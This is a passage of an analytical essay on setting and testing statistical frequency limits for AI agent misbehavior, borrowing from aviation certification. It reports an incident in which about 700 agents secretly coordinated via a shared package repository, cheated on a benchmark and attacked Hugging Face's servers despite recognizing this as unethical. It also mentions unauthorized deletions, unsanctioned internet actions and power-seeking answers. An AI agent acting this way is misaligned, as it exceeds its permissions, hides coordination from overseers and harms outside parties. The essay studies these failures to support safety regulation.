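| Booking agent | 6 minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Pass | Fail |
| Programming agent | 10 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Fail | Pass |

Each agent meets the limit under one unit and exceeds it under the other. The developer of the programming agent could also meet the per-task limit by dividing each ten-hour job into ten tasks, which would not make the agent any safer.

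#### The same problem in aviation

Aircraft certification has a similar problem. *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, compares two systems on an airplane that makes ten-hour flights. One can fail catastrophically at any time, at a constant rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other can do so only during the first half hour of each flight, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Both have a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight, or an average of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so both just meet the limit for catastrophic failures.

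Suppose the manufacturer installs the same two systems on an airplane that makes two-hour flights. The steady system still averages 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the takeoff system averages 5 × 10⁻⁹ and exceeds the limit, because this airplane takes off five times as often for the same number of hours. The FAA's current method divides such a risk by one hour, which would put the takeoff system at 10⁻⁸, over the limit on both airplanes. Aviation has used these limits for decades, and whether a system meets them can still depend on how engineers average the risk.

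The flight hour works as a unit partly because large airliners fly at similar speeds. MathPages argues that the basic measure of risk in transport is deaths per passenger-mile, and that hours can stand in for miles because these airplanes all cruise at about 550 miles per hour. Agent hours have no such fixed relation to useful work. If new chips double a model's speed, its misbehavior rate per hour also doubles, even though its behavior on each task hasn't changed.

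Risk may also vary within a unit. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became argumentative and made up facts during long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. An average rate per response would not have shown how much worse the later responses were. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a failure rate in the classical engineering sense assumes a known distribution of demands on the system, and that AI agents lack one. An agent's failure rate when booking flights is weak evidence of how it will behave when maintaining a server.

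For AI agents, setting limits per task seems the best default, because a task usually involves both work that people want done and opportunities for harm. A regulator would still need to specify typical task lengths and types, and to cap the yearly total of the worst outcomes.

### Setting a total and dividing it

Aviation's limit of one in a billion came from a tolerated accident rate, the share of that rate allotted to aircraft systems, and an assumed number of catastrophic conditions. A similar calculation works for AI, but AI has no long accident record, so someone has to choose the tolerated rate.

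All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a country's AI agents carry out a billion tasks a year, and the country tolerates one catastrophe involving those agents every 100 years, or 0.01 per year. It assigns a tenth of this total to misbehavior by the models and leaves the rest for causes such as human misuse and ordinary software faults. It then gives an equal share to each of 20 kinds of misbehavior:

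limit per task = (tolerated catastrophes per year × share for model misbehavior) ÷ (kinds of misbehavior × tasks per year)

= (0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (20 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

Each kind of misbehavior may therefore cause a catastrophe at most once in 20 trillion tasks.

For a mild class, suppose the country tolerates 10 million incidents a year, each of which costs somebody about $10 in time or money. The same steps give a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per task, or once in 20,000 tasks, for each kind of misbehavior. If all 20 kinds occurred at their limits, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would encounter a minor misbehavior about once every 100 days.

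The next table fills in two classes between these extremes and borrows aviation's names for them.

| Severity class | Loss per event | Tolerated from all causes | Tolerated from model misbehavior | Limit for each kind, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10 | 10 million a year | 1 million a year | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | $10,000 | 10,000 a year | 1,000 a year | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hazardous | $10 million | 10 a year | 1 a year | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
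| Catastrophic | $10 billion | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The catastrophic limit is a billion times stricter than the minor one, compared with a million times in aviation. Each class is a thousand times more costly and a thousand times rarer than the one before, so the limits allow the same expected loss from model misbehavior in each class. That loss is $10 million a year per class, or $40 million in all, which is four cents per task. A country that wanted to be especially strict about catastrophes would have to lower the catastrophic limit further.

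#### Why the limit is so much stricter than aviation's

If the average task takes six minutes, the catastrophic limit is 5 × 10⁻¹³ per agent hour, which is 2,000 times stricter than aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. It is stricter because the AI example allows fewer catastrophes over more hours, not because AI is more dangerous per hour. Aviation's total for all systems is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would allow one severe accident a year at 10 million flight hours a year. The AI example allows one catastrophe in 1,000 years, with ten times as many hours each year, so its total per hour is 10,000 times stricter. That total is divided among 20 misbehaviors, while aviation's is divided among 100 failures, which makes each AI limit five times looser.

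The figure also depends on how much people use the agents. If use grows to 10 billion tasks a year under the same limit, the total tolerated rate of catastrophes from model misbehavior rises from one in 1,000 years to one in 100 years. To prevent this, the regulator would have to tighten the limit tenfold. Aviation's limits also allow more accidents as traffic grows, but the use of AI agents could grow much faster than air travel.

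Developers could make a similar mistake if each divides the whole country's allowance by only its own number of tasks. If five companies each handle 200 million of the billion tasks, each would get a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ per task, and together they could cause five times as many catastrophes as the country meant to tolerate.

The definition of a catastrophe makes an even larger difference. At one catastrophe every 100 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 a year if a catastrophe kills two people, the FAA's minimum, and 10,000 a year if it kills a million, as on the experts' scale. Few people who would accept the first figure would accept the second, so the tolerable total has to depend on how the severity classes are defined.

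#### How to divide the total

The main advantage of equal shares is that they are easy to calculate. Some misbehaviors may be much harder to prevent than others, and a regulator could give those a larger share if the total stayed the same. It could also reserve part of the total for unlisted misbehaviors, in line with the buffer that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. Reserving half would lower the catastrophic limit to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per task.

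The calculation also assumes that every task offers a chance to cause a catastrophe. If only one task in a thousand gives an agent the necessary access, the same total allows a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for each of those tasks. This resembles the airplane system that can fail only around takeoff. The dependence on access also suggests that restricting it could reduce the risk more than improving the model's behavior would. If an operator cuts the number of such tasks by a factor of ten, the risk falls by the same factor without any change in the model.

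#### Applying the table to a deleted file

Suppose an agent makes an unauthorized deletion in one task out of 100,000, and is equally likely to do so in any task. In 90 percent of its tasks it can reach only temporary files. In 9.9 percent it can reach files that staff could restore, so a deletion would be minor. In the remaining 0.1 percent it can reach files that nobody could restore, so a deletion would be major.

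| How the deletions are classed | Rate per task | Limit per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By setting: restorable files (minor) | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Pass |
| By setting: irreplaceable files (major) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Pass |
| All deletions by the worst credible harm anywhere (major) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Fail, by a factor of 200 |

The agent passes comfortably if analysts assign deletions a severity class for each setting, but fails badly if they assign the same class in every setting. Even with separate classes, the same agent could fail if customers used it differently. If they used it for irreplaceable files in 1 percent of tasks instead of 0.1 percent, the rate of major deletions would rise to 10⁻⁷, twice the limit. A developer would therefore have to keep checking how customers use the system.

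### How existing work combines frequency and severity

Rabanser and colleagues combine the two in a single safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Another language model read the record of each run, looked for violations of the listed rules, and rated the severity of any errors from 0 to 10. The researchers converted these ratings into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a task had several violations, only the most severe counted.

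On the airline tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, and severe violations were rare. The drop in violations is encouraging because the paper's overall measure of reliability, which includes things like consistency between runs, improved only slightly over the same period. But the airline results come from 26 tasks, each run five times under normal conditions. A single violation in 130 runs is a rate of almost 1 percent, so the test reveals little about how often rarer violations occur. The researchers also acknowledge that using a language model as the judge introduces its own reliability problems.

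The formula is a poor substitute for a table of limits because it lets mild and severe violations offset each other. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a violation of the highest severity in 1 percent of tasks or only the mildest violations in 4 percent. The most severe violation counts just four times as much as the mildest, whereas the losses in the illustrative table differ by a factor of a billion. The conversion also narrows the differences between the judge's ratings. For example, exposing personal data receives only the middle weight, although the judge's instructions describe it as high severity.

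The researchers recognize part of this problem and keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. But the safety score is also an average, taken over severities, so it can hide the same agent. Their separate counts of low, medium and high severity violations would be more useful to a regulator, who could compare each count with its own limit.

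Wisakanto and colleagues use much wider scales. Each likelihood level gives the odds per attempt, and neighboring levels differ by a factor of ten. Assessors combine a likelihood level with a harm severity level to get a risk level from 0 to 9. The framework uses broad bands because many AI risks have little or no historical data. Engineers also can't estimate a neural network's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, as they do for an airplane, because the network does not divide neatly into components with known failure rates.

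Such scales avoid the worst compression of ordinary risk matrices, but a tenfold band is coarse for a pass-or-fail limit. The FAA's usual leeway is only two or three times the limit, so an AI system could be well over a limit and still share a band with systems that meet it. The framework does, however, add up the assessed risks in a final report card, which aviation's limits on separate failure conditions do not require. It does not set allowed frequencies, so the people who use the report card have to decide which risk levels they will accept.

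## Can such low rates be demonstrated for an AI system?

A developer can show that mild misbehavior is rare enough by running an AI system many times and counting how often it misbehaves. Stricter limits require more runs, and the limits for the most severe misbehavior would require far more than anyone could carry out. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how often a model will do something it has rarely or never done in testing. These methods reduce the number of runs needed, but so far by much less than the strictest limits would require.

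### How many clean trials a limit takes

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without misbehaving. Its true misbehavior rate could still be above zero, because the test may have missed the tasks that go wrong. If the rate is p per task and the tasks are independent, the probability of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5 percent:

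(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The number of failure-free trials needed to show that the rate is below a limit is therefore about three divided by that limit.

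| Limit | Clean trials needed | Time for one system, at an hour per trial | Time for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

These are minimum figures. If the system fails once, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 58 percent more trials to demonstrate the same limit. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5 percent chance of passing the test without a failure. A system whose rate is a tenth of the limit still fails the test about one time in four.

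Showing that a system exceeds a limit is much easier than showing that it meets one. If the limit is 10⁻⁵ per task and an agent misbehaves twice in the first 100 tasks of a 300,000-task test, those two failures are enough to show that it exceeds the limit, and the test can stop there.

The rule of three also requires independent trials that resemble real use. Rabanser and colleagues' 130 airline runs repeated the same 26 tasks. An agent that handles a request properly once will probably do so again, so these runs provide less information than 130 different tasks would. Even 130 independent runs without a failure would only show that the rate is below about 2.3 percent.

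### Why testing fails for flight software

Aviation engineers faced this problem with ordinary software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

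The two NASA researchers then asked whether programmers could use the trend in a program's failures instead. In a reliability growth model, programmers fix each bug that testing uncovers, measure how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

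Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because no practical experiment could confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. AI agents partly fit this description, because a developer can run thousands of copies and simulate months of customers' work in a few days. However, the tester must also check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. An agent's misbehavior may be one command in a record of several hundred, so checking the records could easily cost more than running the agent.

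Other specialists in software reliability reached similar conclusions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical requirements, which are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, later described the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". The international functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software in its strictest class, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognizes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

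### What prior evidence can add

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian argument uses what the developer knew before the test. The developer assigns a probability to each possible misbehavior rate based on that knowledge, then updates those probabilities with the test results.

The simplest version treats prior evidence as failure-free trials already run. If experience with similar systems is worth m such trials, the upper bound on the failure rate after n new ones is about 3/(m + n). A developer who runs a million tests and wants to claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ needs prior evidence worth 2.999 billion trials. The tests add almost nothing, so anyone who doubts the prior evidence has no reason to accept the claim. With no prior evidence, a system that has run for a million hours without failing has only an even chance of running another million without failing.

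Prior evidence is more useful when it gives a reason to think the failure is impossible. An agent that has no access to a database, for instance, cannot delete it. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that the access controls work, in which case the deletion rate is zero. If the controls are faulty, the agent deletes the database at some unknown rate p. After n clean tasks, the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, is

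average rate = (0.1 × p × e⁻ᵖⁿ) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻ᵖⁿ)

If p is high, the tests would almost certainly have revealed the fault, and if p is very low, the fault adds little risk. The worst case is a p of about 1/n, which gives an average rate of about 0.04/n.

| Prior confidence that the failure is impossible | Clean tasks needed for an average rate of 10⁻⁹, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | 1 billion |
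| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |

This is a large saving, but only if the engineers' confidence is justified. They can inspect an access control and try to bypass it, but it is much harder to justify being 99 percent sure that a neural network with full access would never delete the database. Bayesian arguments are therefore more promising for the restrictions around a model than for the model's own propensities.

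### Uses that the test did not cover

Test results also depend on the mix of tasks. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) account for this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* by measuring reliability as the probability that a model misclassifies an input drawn at random from its expected use.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to allow for unfamiliar uses. In its example, a car's image recognition component may miss a stop sign without warning at most 0.2 percent of the time, and the developer wants 99.99 percent confidence that it meets this limit. To pass a test on 100,000 images of German stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149. A component exactly at the limit would miss about 200, so the stricter threshold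 makes it unlikely that a component over the limit passes by chance.

The car might also cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Because nobody can test every such situation, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside the conditions it was designed for. The developer must then meet a stricter limit in the test:

tested limit = (overall limit − share of use outside scope) ÷ (1 − share of use outside scope)

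If 0.05 percent of use is outside the scope, the tested limit falls from 0.2 percent to about 0.15 percent.

The allowance is workable at 0.2 percent but not at aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹, where fewer than one use in a billion could be outside the tested scope. Nobody could promise that for a general-purpose agent whose customers keep giving it new tasks. It is pessimistic to assume that every unfamiliar task ends in failure, but even if only one in a thousand did, unfamiliar tasks could make up no more than a millionth of all use.

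### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Language models have one advantage over most systems that engineers test, because someone with access to a model can use the probabilities it calculates to estimate how often a rare response would occur. The model normally generates text by choosing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to those probabilities.

The main technique is importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each bad response:

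weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to produce each of those 200. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated rate for the original is 0.2 in 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. Finding 200 harmful responses by sampling the original directly would have taken about a million responses.

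*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this to five fairly small models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers first showed why testing a single answer per request is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of the requests.

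The researchers then created unsafe versions of the models by adjusting their internal activations and used importance sampling to estimate the original models' rates. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the researchers could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses.

These estimates apply to one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to defeat the safety training, the rates often changed by several powers of ten. The model Phi-4 had an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, which is 300 million times higher. The lower figure is far too small to check with the researchers' 10,000 direct samples, but even a large error in it would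 leave an enormous gap. A very low rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what customers will encounter.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often don't have, and it relies on another language model to classify responses as harmful or not. The experiments covered only single responses from models that do not reason at length before answering, so they don't show how well the method would work for agents.

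#### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can also fail without obvious warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the problem as under-coverage, which occurs when the altered model rarely produces some of the failures the original can produce. Suppose 99 percent of an agent's harmful actions come from misreading instructions and 1 percent from following malicious text on a website. If the altered model makes only the second kind more common, a tester may never see the first kind and would then estimate a rate a hundred times too low.

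Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They pause it partway through many responses, copy the ones that seem to be heading toward the rare outcome, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the weight of the response it was copied from, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

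The efficiency gain was small in their detailed test, which measured how often a tiny story-writing model produced a toxic story from one prompt. The true rate was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but a version that used only the toxicity score to choose which responses to copy was less efficient than direct sampling. The best version's estimates averaged close to the true rate over 40 runs, but the spread between runs was larger than that average.

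The method is useful to regulators, who may change their definition of misbehavior. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story, they could reuse the old samples to estimate the new rate with little error. The methods based on altered models underestimated that rate by about 60 percent under the broadest definition.

#### Rates near one in a billion

Researchers have tested methods for estimating rates near aviation's catastrophic limit, but in very simple models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to follow a random string of tokens. They found the true rates, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

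Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the rare token. Another method didn't need to find such inputs. It split the model's internal state into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined each first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The reasoning resembles aviation's calculation from parts and has the same weakness, because the result is wrong if the two parts are related.

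Importance sampling did best in that study, but Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a developer who needs the estimate would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that assumed independence tended to overestimate.

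Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the samples pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the estimated rate is 10⁻⁹. The method had less overall bias than the others, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it badly underestimated some rates. For a safety limit, overestimating a rate is usually safer than underestimating it, so a regulator might reasonably prefer a more biased method.

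In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe the field as "still in its infancy". That seems fair, because predicting one token in a four-layer model is much simpler than predicting whether an agent will disable a company's backups.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may care less about one prompt than about the worst of the millions that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a much smaller test to forecast how bad that prompt will be.

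They start by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. The researchers found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of that probability by roughly the same factor. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger samples.

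As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast assumes it will keep shrinking by that factor with each tenfold increase in prompts.

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forecast |
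| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

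In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were usually accurate, but the researchers caution that a model's answers may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

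The forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. This assumption will often fail, because attackers change their prompts once they learn what works and customers find new uses.

A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is still useful as a warning, but it is too rough to show compliance with a limit. For example, if testing finds no harmful answers in 1,000 prompts but the trend points to a rate of one in 100,000, the developer can fix the problem before release.

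### Measured rates beside the limits

Some measured rates of AI misbehavior are so high that a small test is enough to detect them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is a rate of 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent.

The test ran with classifiers disabled, so its result does not show how often the same actions would occur with those safeguards in place. But the measured rate is about 1,600 times the limit for even the mildest class in the illustrative table of AI limits, 5 × 10⁻⁵ per task. If the classifiers stopped 99 percent of the actions, the rate would still be about 16 times that limit. Ordinary customers' tasks might provoke such actions much less often than the test did, but only data from real use could show whether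 they do.

### Which severity classes can be tested?

The next table applies the rule of three to the illustrative limits, which were based on a billion agent tasks a year. It uses an assumed cost of 10 cents to run and check each test task. The last column gives the time needed to demonstrate each limit if someone instead monitored every task in the country and saw no misbehavior of that kind.

| Severity class | Limit for each kind, per task | Clean tasks needed | Cost of testing | Time needed to monitor real use |
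|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | $6,000 | 32 minutes |
| Major | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 million | $6 million | 22 days |
| Hazardous | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 60 billion | $6 billion | 60 years |
| Catastrophic | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 60 trillion | $6 trillion | 60,000 years |

A developer can test for minor misbehavior before release at little cost. The main difficulty is finding 60,000 tasks that resemble what customers will ask for.

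For major misbehavior, a large developer might be able to pay for the test, but 60 million realistic tasks would be hard to create, and differences between simulated tasks and real use could matter more than the number of runs. Monitoring after release is more convincing, but it means accepting some harm. An agent exactly at the limit would cause about three incidents in 60 million tasks, each costing $10,000. A developer could limit the damage by releasing the agent to a few customers first.

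If the monitor catches only a tenth of the incidents, the developer needs ten times as many tasks, which turns 22 days into more than seven months. False alarms add work too. If the monitor wrongly flags one task in 10,000, someone has to review 6,000 harmless cases in every 60 million tasks.

Neither testing nor monitoring can establish the hazardous and catastrophic limits, even for a heavily used system. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a perfect monitor could show in a little over a day that a behavior occurs in fewer than one message in a billion. But a behavior at that rate would occur two or three times a day, which nobody would tolerate for a catastrophe. When a limit comes from a tolerable number of events per year, monitoring takes about three times the average interval between tolerated events, however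 heavily people use the system. If the country tolerates one hazardous event of a given kind every 20 years, monitoring would take 60 years, and developers will have replaced the model long before then.

For these classes, a developer can at most estimate the rate indirectly, from events common enough to measure. For example, the earlier rate of 10⁻⁸ for irreversible deletions came from multiplying the rate of all unauthorized deletions (10⁻⁵) by the share of tasks that involve irreplaceable files (0.1 percent). A million test tasks would produce about ten unauthorized deletions, enough for a rough estimate, whereas observing ten irreversible ones would take a billion tasks. The multiplication is valid only if the agent is as likely to delete irreplaceable files as temporary ones, and as likely to do so in real use as in a test. The second condition may not hold for a model that can recognize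 tests.

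## Does AI misbehavior resemble the failures the scheme was made for?

Aviation's frequency limits suit parts that fail at a steady rate, independently of one another and without purpose. Engineers also learn little about the rest of the airplane from one such failure. AI misbehavior differs in all these ways, but some of the differences are less serious than they first appear, because aviation has had to deal with software too.

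### Does a model have a stable misbehavior rate?

Pumps of the same type wear out in similar ways, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from service records and expect it to hold next year. A model's misbehavior rate changes with what people ask it to do, which tools it can use and which version is running. Critics can reasonably object that a model therefore has no single rate to compare with a limit.

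The best reply is that ordinary software has the same problem and still has a meaningful failure probability. If a program always fails on certain inputs, and one in 10,000 of the inputs it receives is of that kind, it fails on average once in 10,000 uses. That figure holds only for that pattern of use, but hardware failure rates also depend on operating conditions. Under FAA guidance, installed equipment should operate in conditions no harsher than those for which the manufacturer qualified it.

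Language models are closer to hardware than ordinary software is, in that their failures can be random. A model normally picks each token at random, so it can handle a request properly 99 times and misbehave the hundredth time. Testers can measure the probability of misbehavior by repeating the request.

An average over many requests can still mislead. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random. They therefore measure consistency separately, by running each task several times and calculating

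consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. They then average the result over all tasks. An agent that always fails one task in ten and always completes the others scores 1. An agent that fails every task one time in ten scores 0.64, although both fail 10 percent of the time overall. An operator could simply keep the consistent agent away from the task it cannot do. But for a customer who needs only that task, its failure rate is 100 percent.

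Updates are a harder problem. When a manufacturer modifies a certified airplane, the FAA expects it to at least check how the change affects the existing safety assessment, and sometimes the old evidence still applies. For example, engineers can often show that a new cabin light doesn't affect the brakes. Retraining a model changes weights that it uses for many different tasks, so a developer has much less reason to assume that old test results still hold. Even if a model has a usable misbehavior rate, the developer may have to measure it again after every update.

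### Do copies of a model misbehave independently?

Engineers may multiply failure rates only if the failures are independent. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave will often lead the others to misbehave too. Copies that can exchange messages can also influence one another. In July 2026, the same situation led copies of a model at OpenAI to misbehave, and copies also influenced one another through messages.

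#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

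OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but they installed software through a shared internal package repository. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving messages there in the names of directories. ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can exploit the specified flaw in 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the repository as a message board.

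Early on July 11, an agent found a way to read files on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, and about 700 joined in all. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

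OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and reports that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. According to METR, about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on that model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

The misbehavior rate is hard to state because it depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. They were about 58 percent of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined the attack. Nobody retrained the model during the attack, so the differences reflect what the agents had found and read.

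Some of the agreement between agents came from messages. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. But the copies could also arrive at the same idea without messages. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6. By July 8 a new group of agents had set up another, and about five hours later an agent unaware of it started the board that most of them went on to use.

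#### How equal averages can hide a large simultaneous failure

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with an average 1 percent chance of misbehaving on a given day. The danger depends heavily on how correlated their misbehavior is.

| Relation between the agents | Average rate per agent | Number that misbehave on a typical day | Chance that at least 100 misbehave on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
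| Each misbehaves independently | 1% | About 10 | Less than 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| On one day in 1,000, a shared trigger makes 90 percent of them misbehave | 1% | About 9 | 0.1% |
| All misbehave on one day in 100, and none on other days | 1% | 0 | 1% |

If each misbehavior costs $10,000, the average loss is $100,000 a day in all three cases. The averages differ when a large group can do something that a few agents cannot. If misbehavior by 100 or more agents at once causes another $1 billion in damage, independent agents add practically nothing to the average daily loss, the shared trigger adds $1 million, and the all-or-none pattern adds $10 million.

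METR found that agents on the board reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others. But agents also overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a plan.

A test can miss this kind of risk. If the company tests all 1,000 of the all-or-none agents on one day, there is a 99 percent chance that none misbehave. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3 percent for their misbehavior rate, when the true rate is 1 percent. Testing one agent at a time on many different days would give the right average but not reveal that the agents misbehave together.

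The FAA counts failures that may share a cause as a single failure. A table for AI could follow the same principle by listing "many agents acting together" as a separate misbehavior, with its own severity class and limit. Testers would then have to run large groups of agents together and look for shared triggers. They could do this only for triggers someone had thought of, and they might miss some. OpenAI, for example, had not designed its package repository as a way for agents to send messages.

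### Attackers and agents that search for weaknesses

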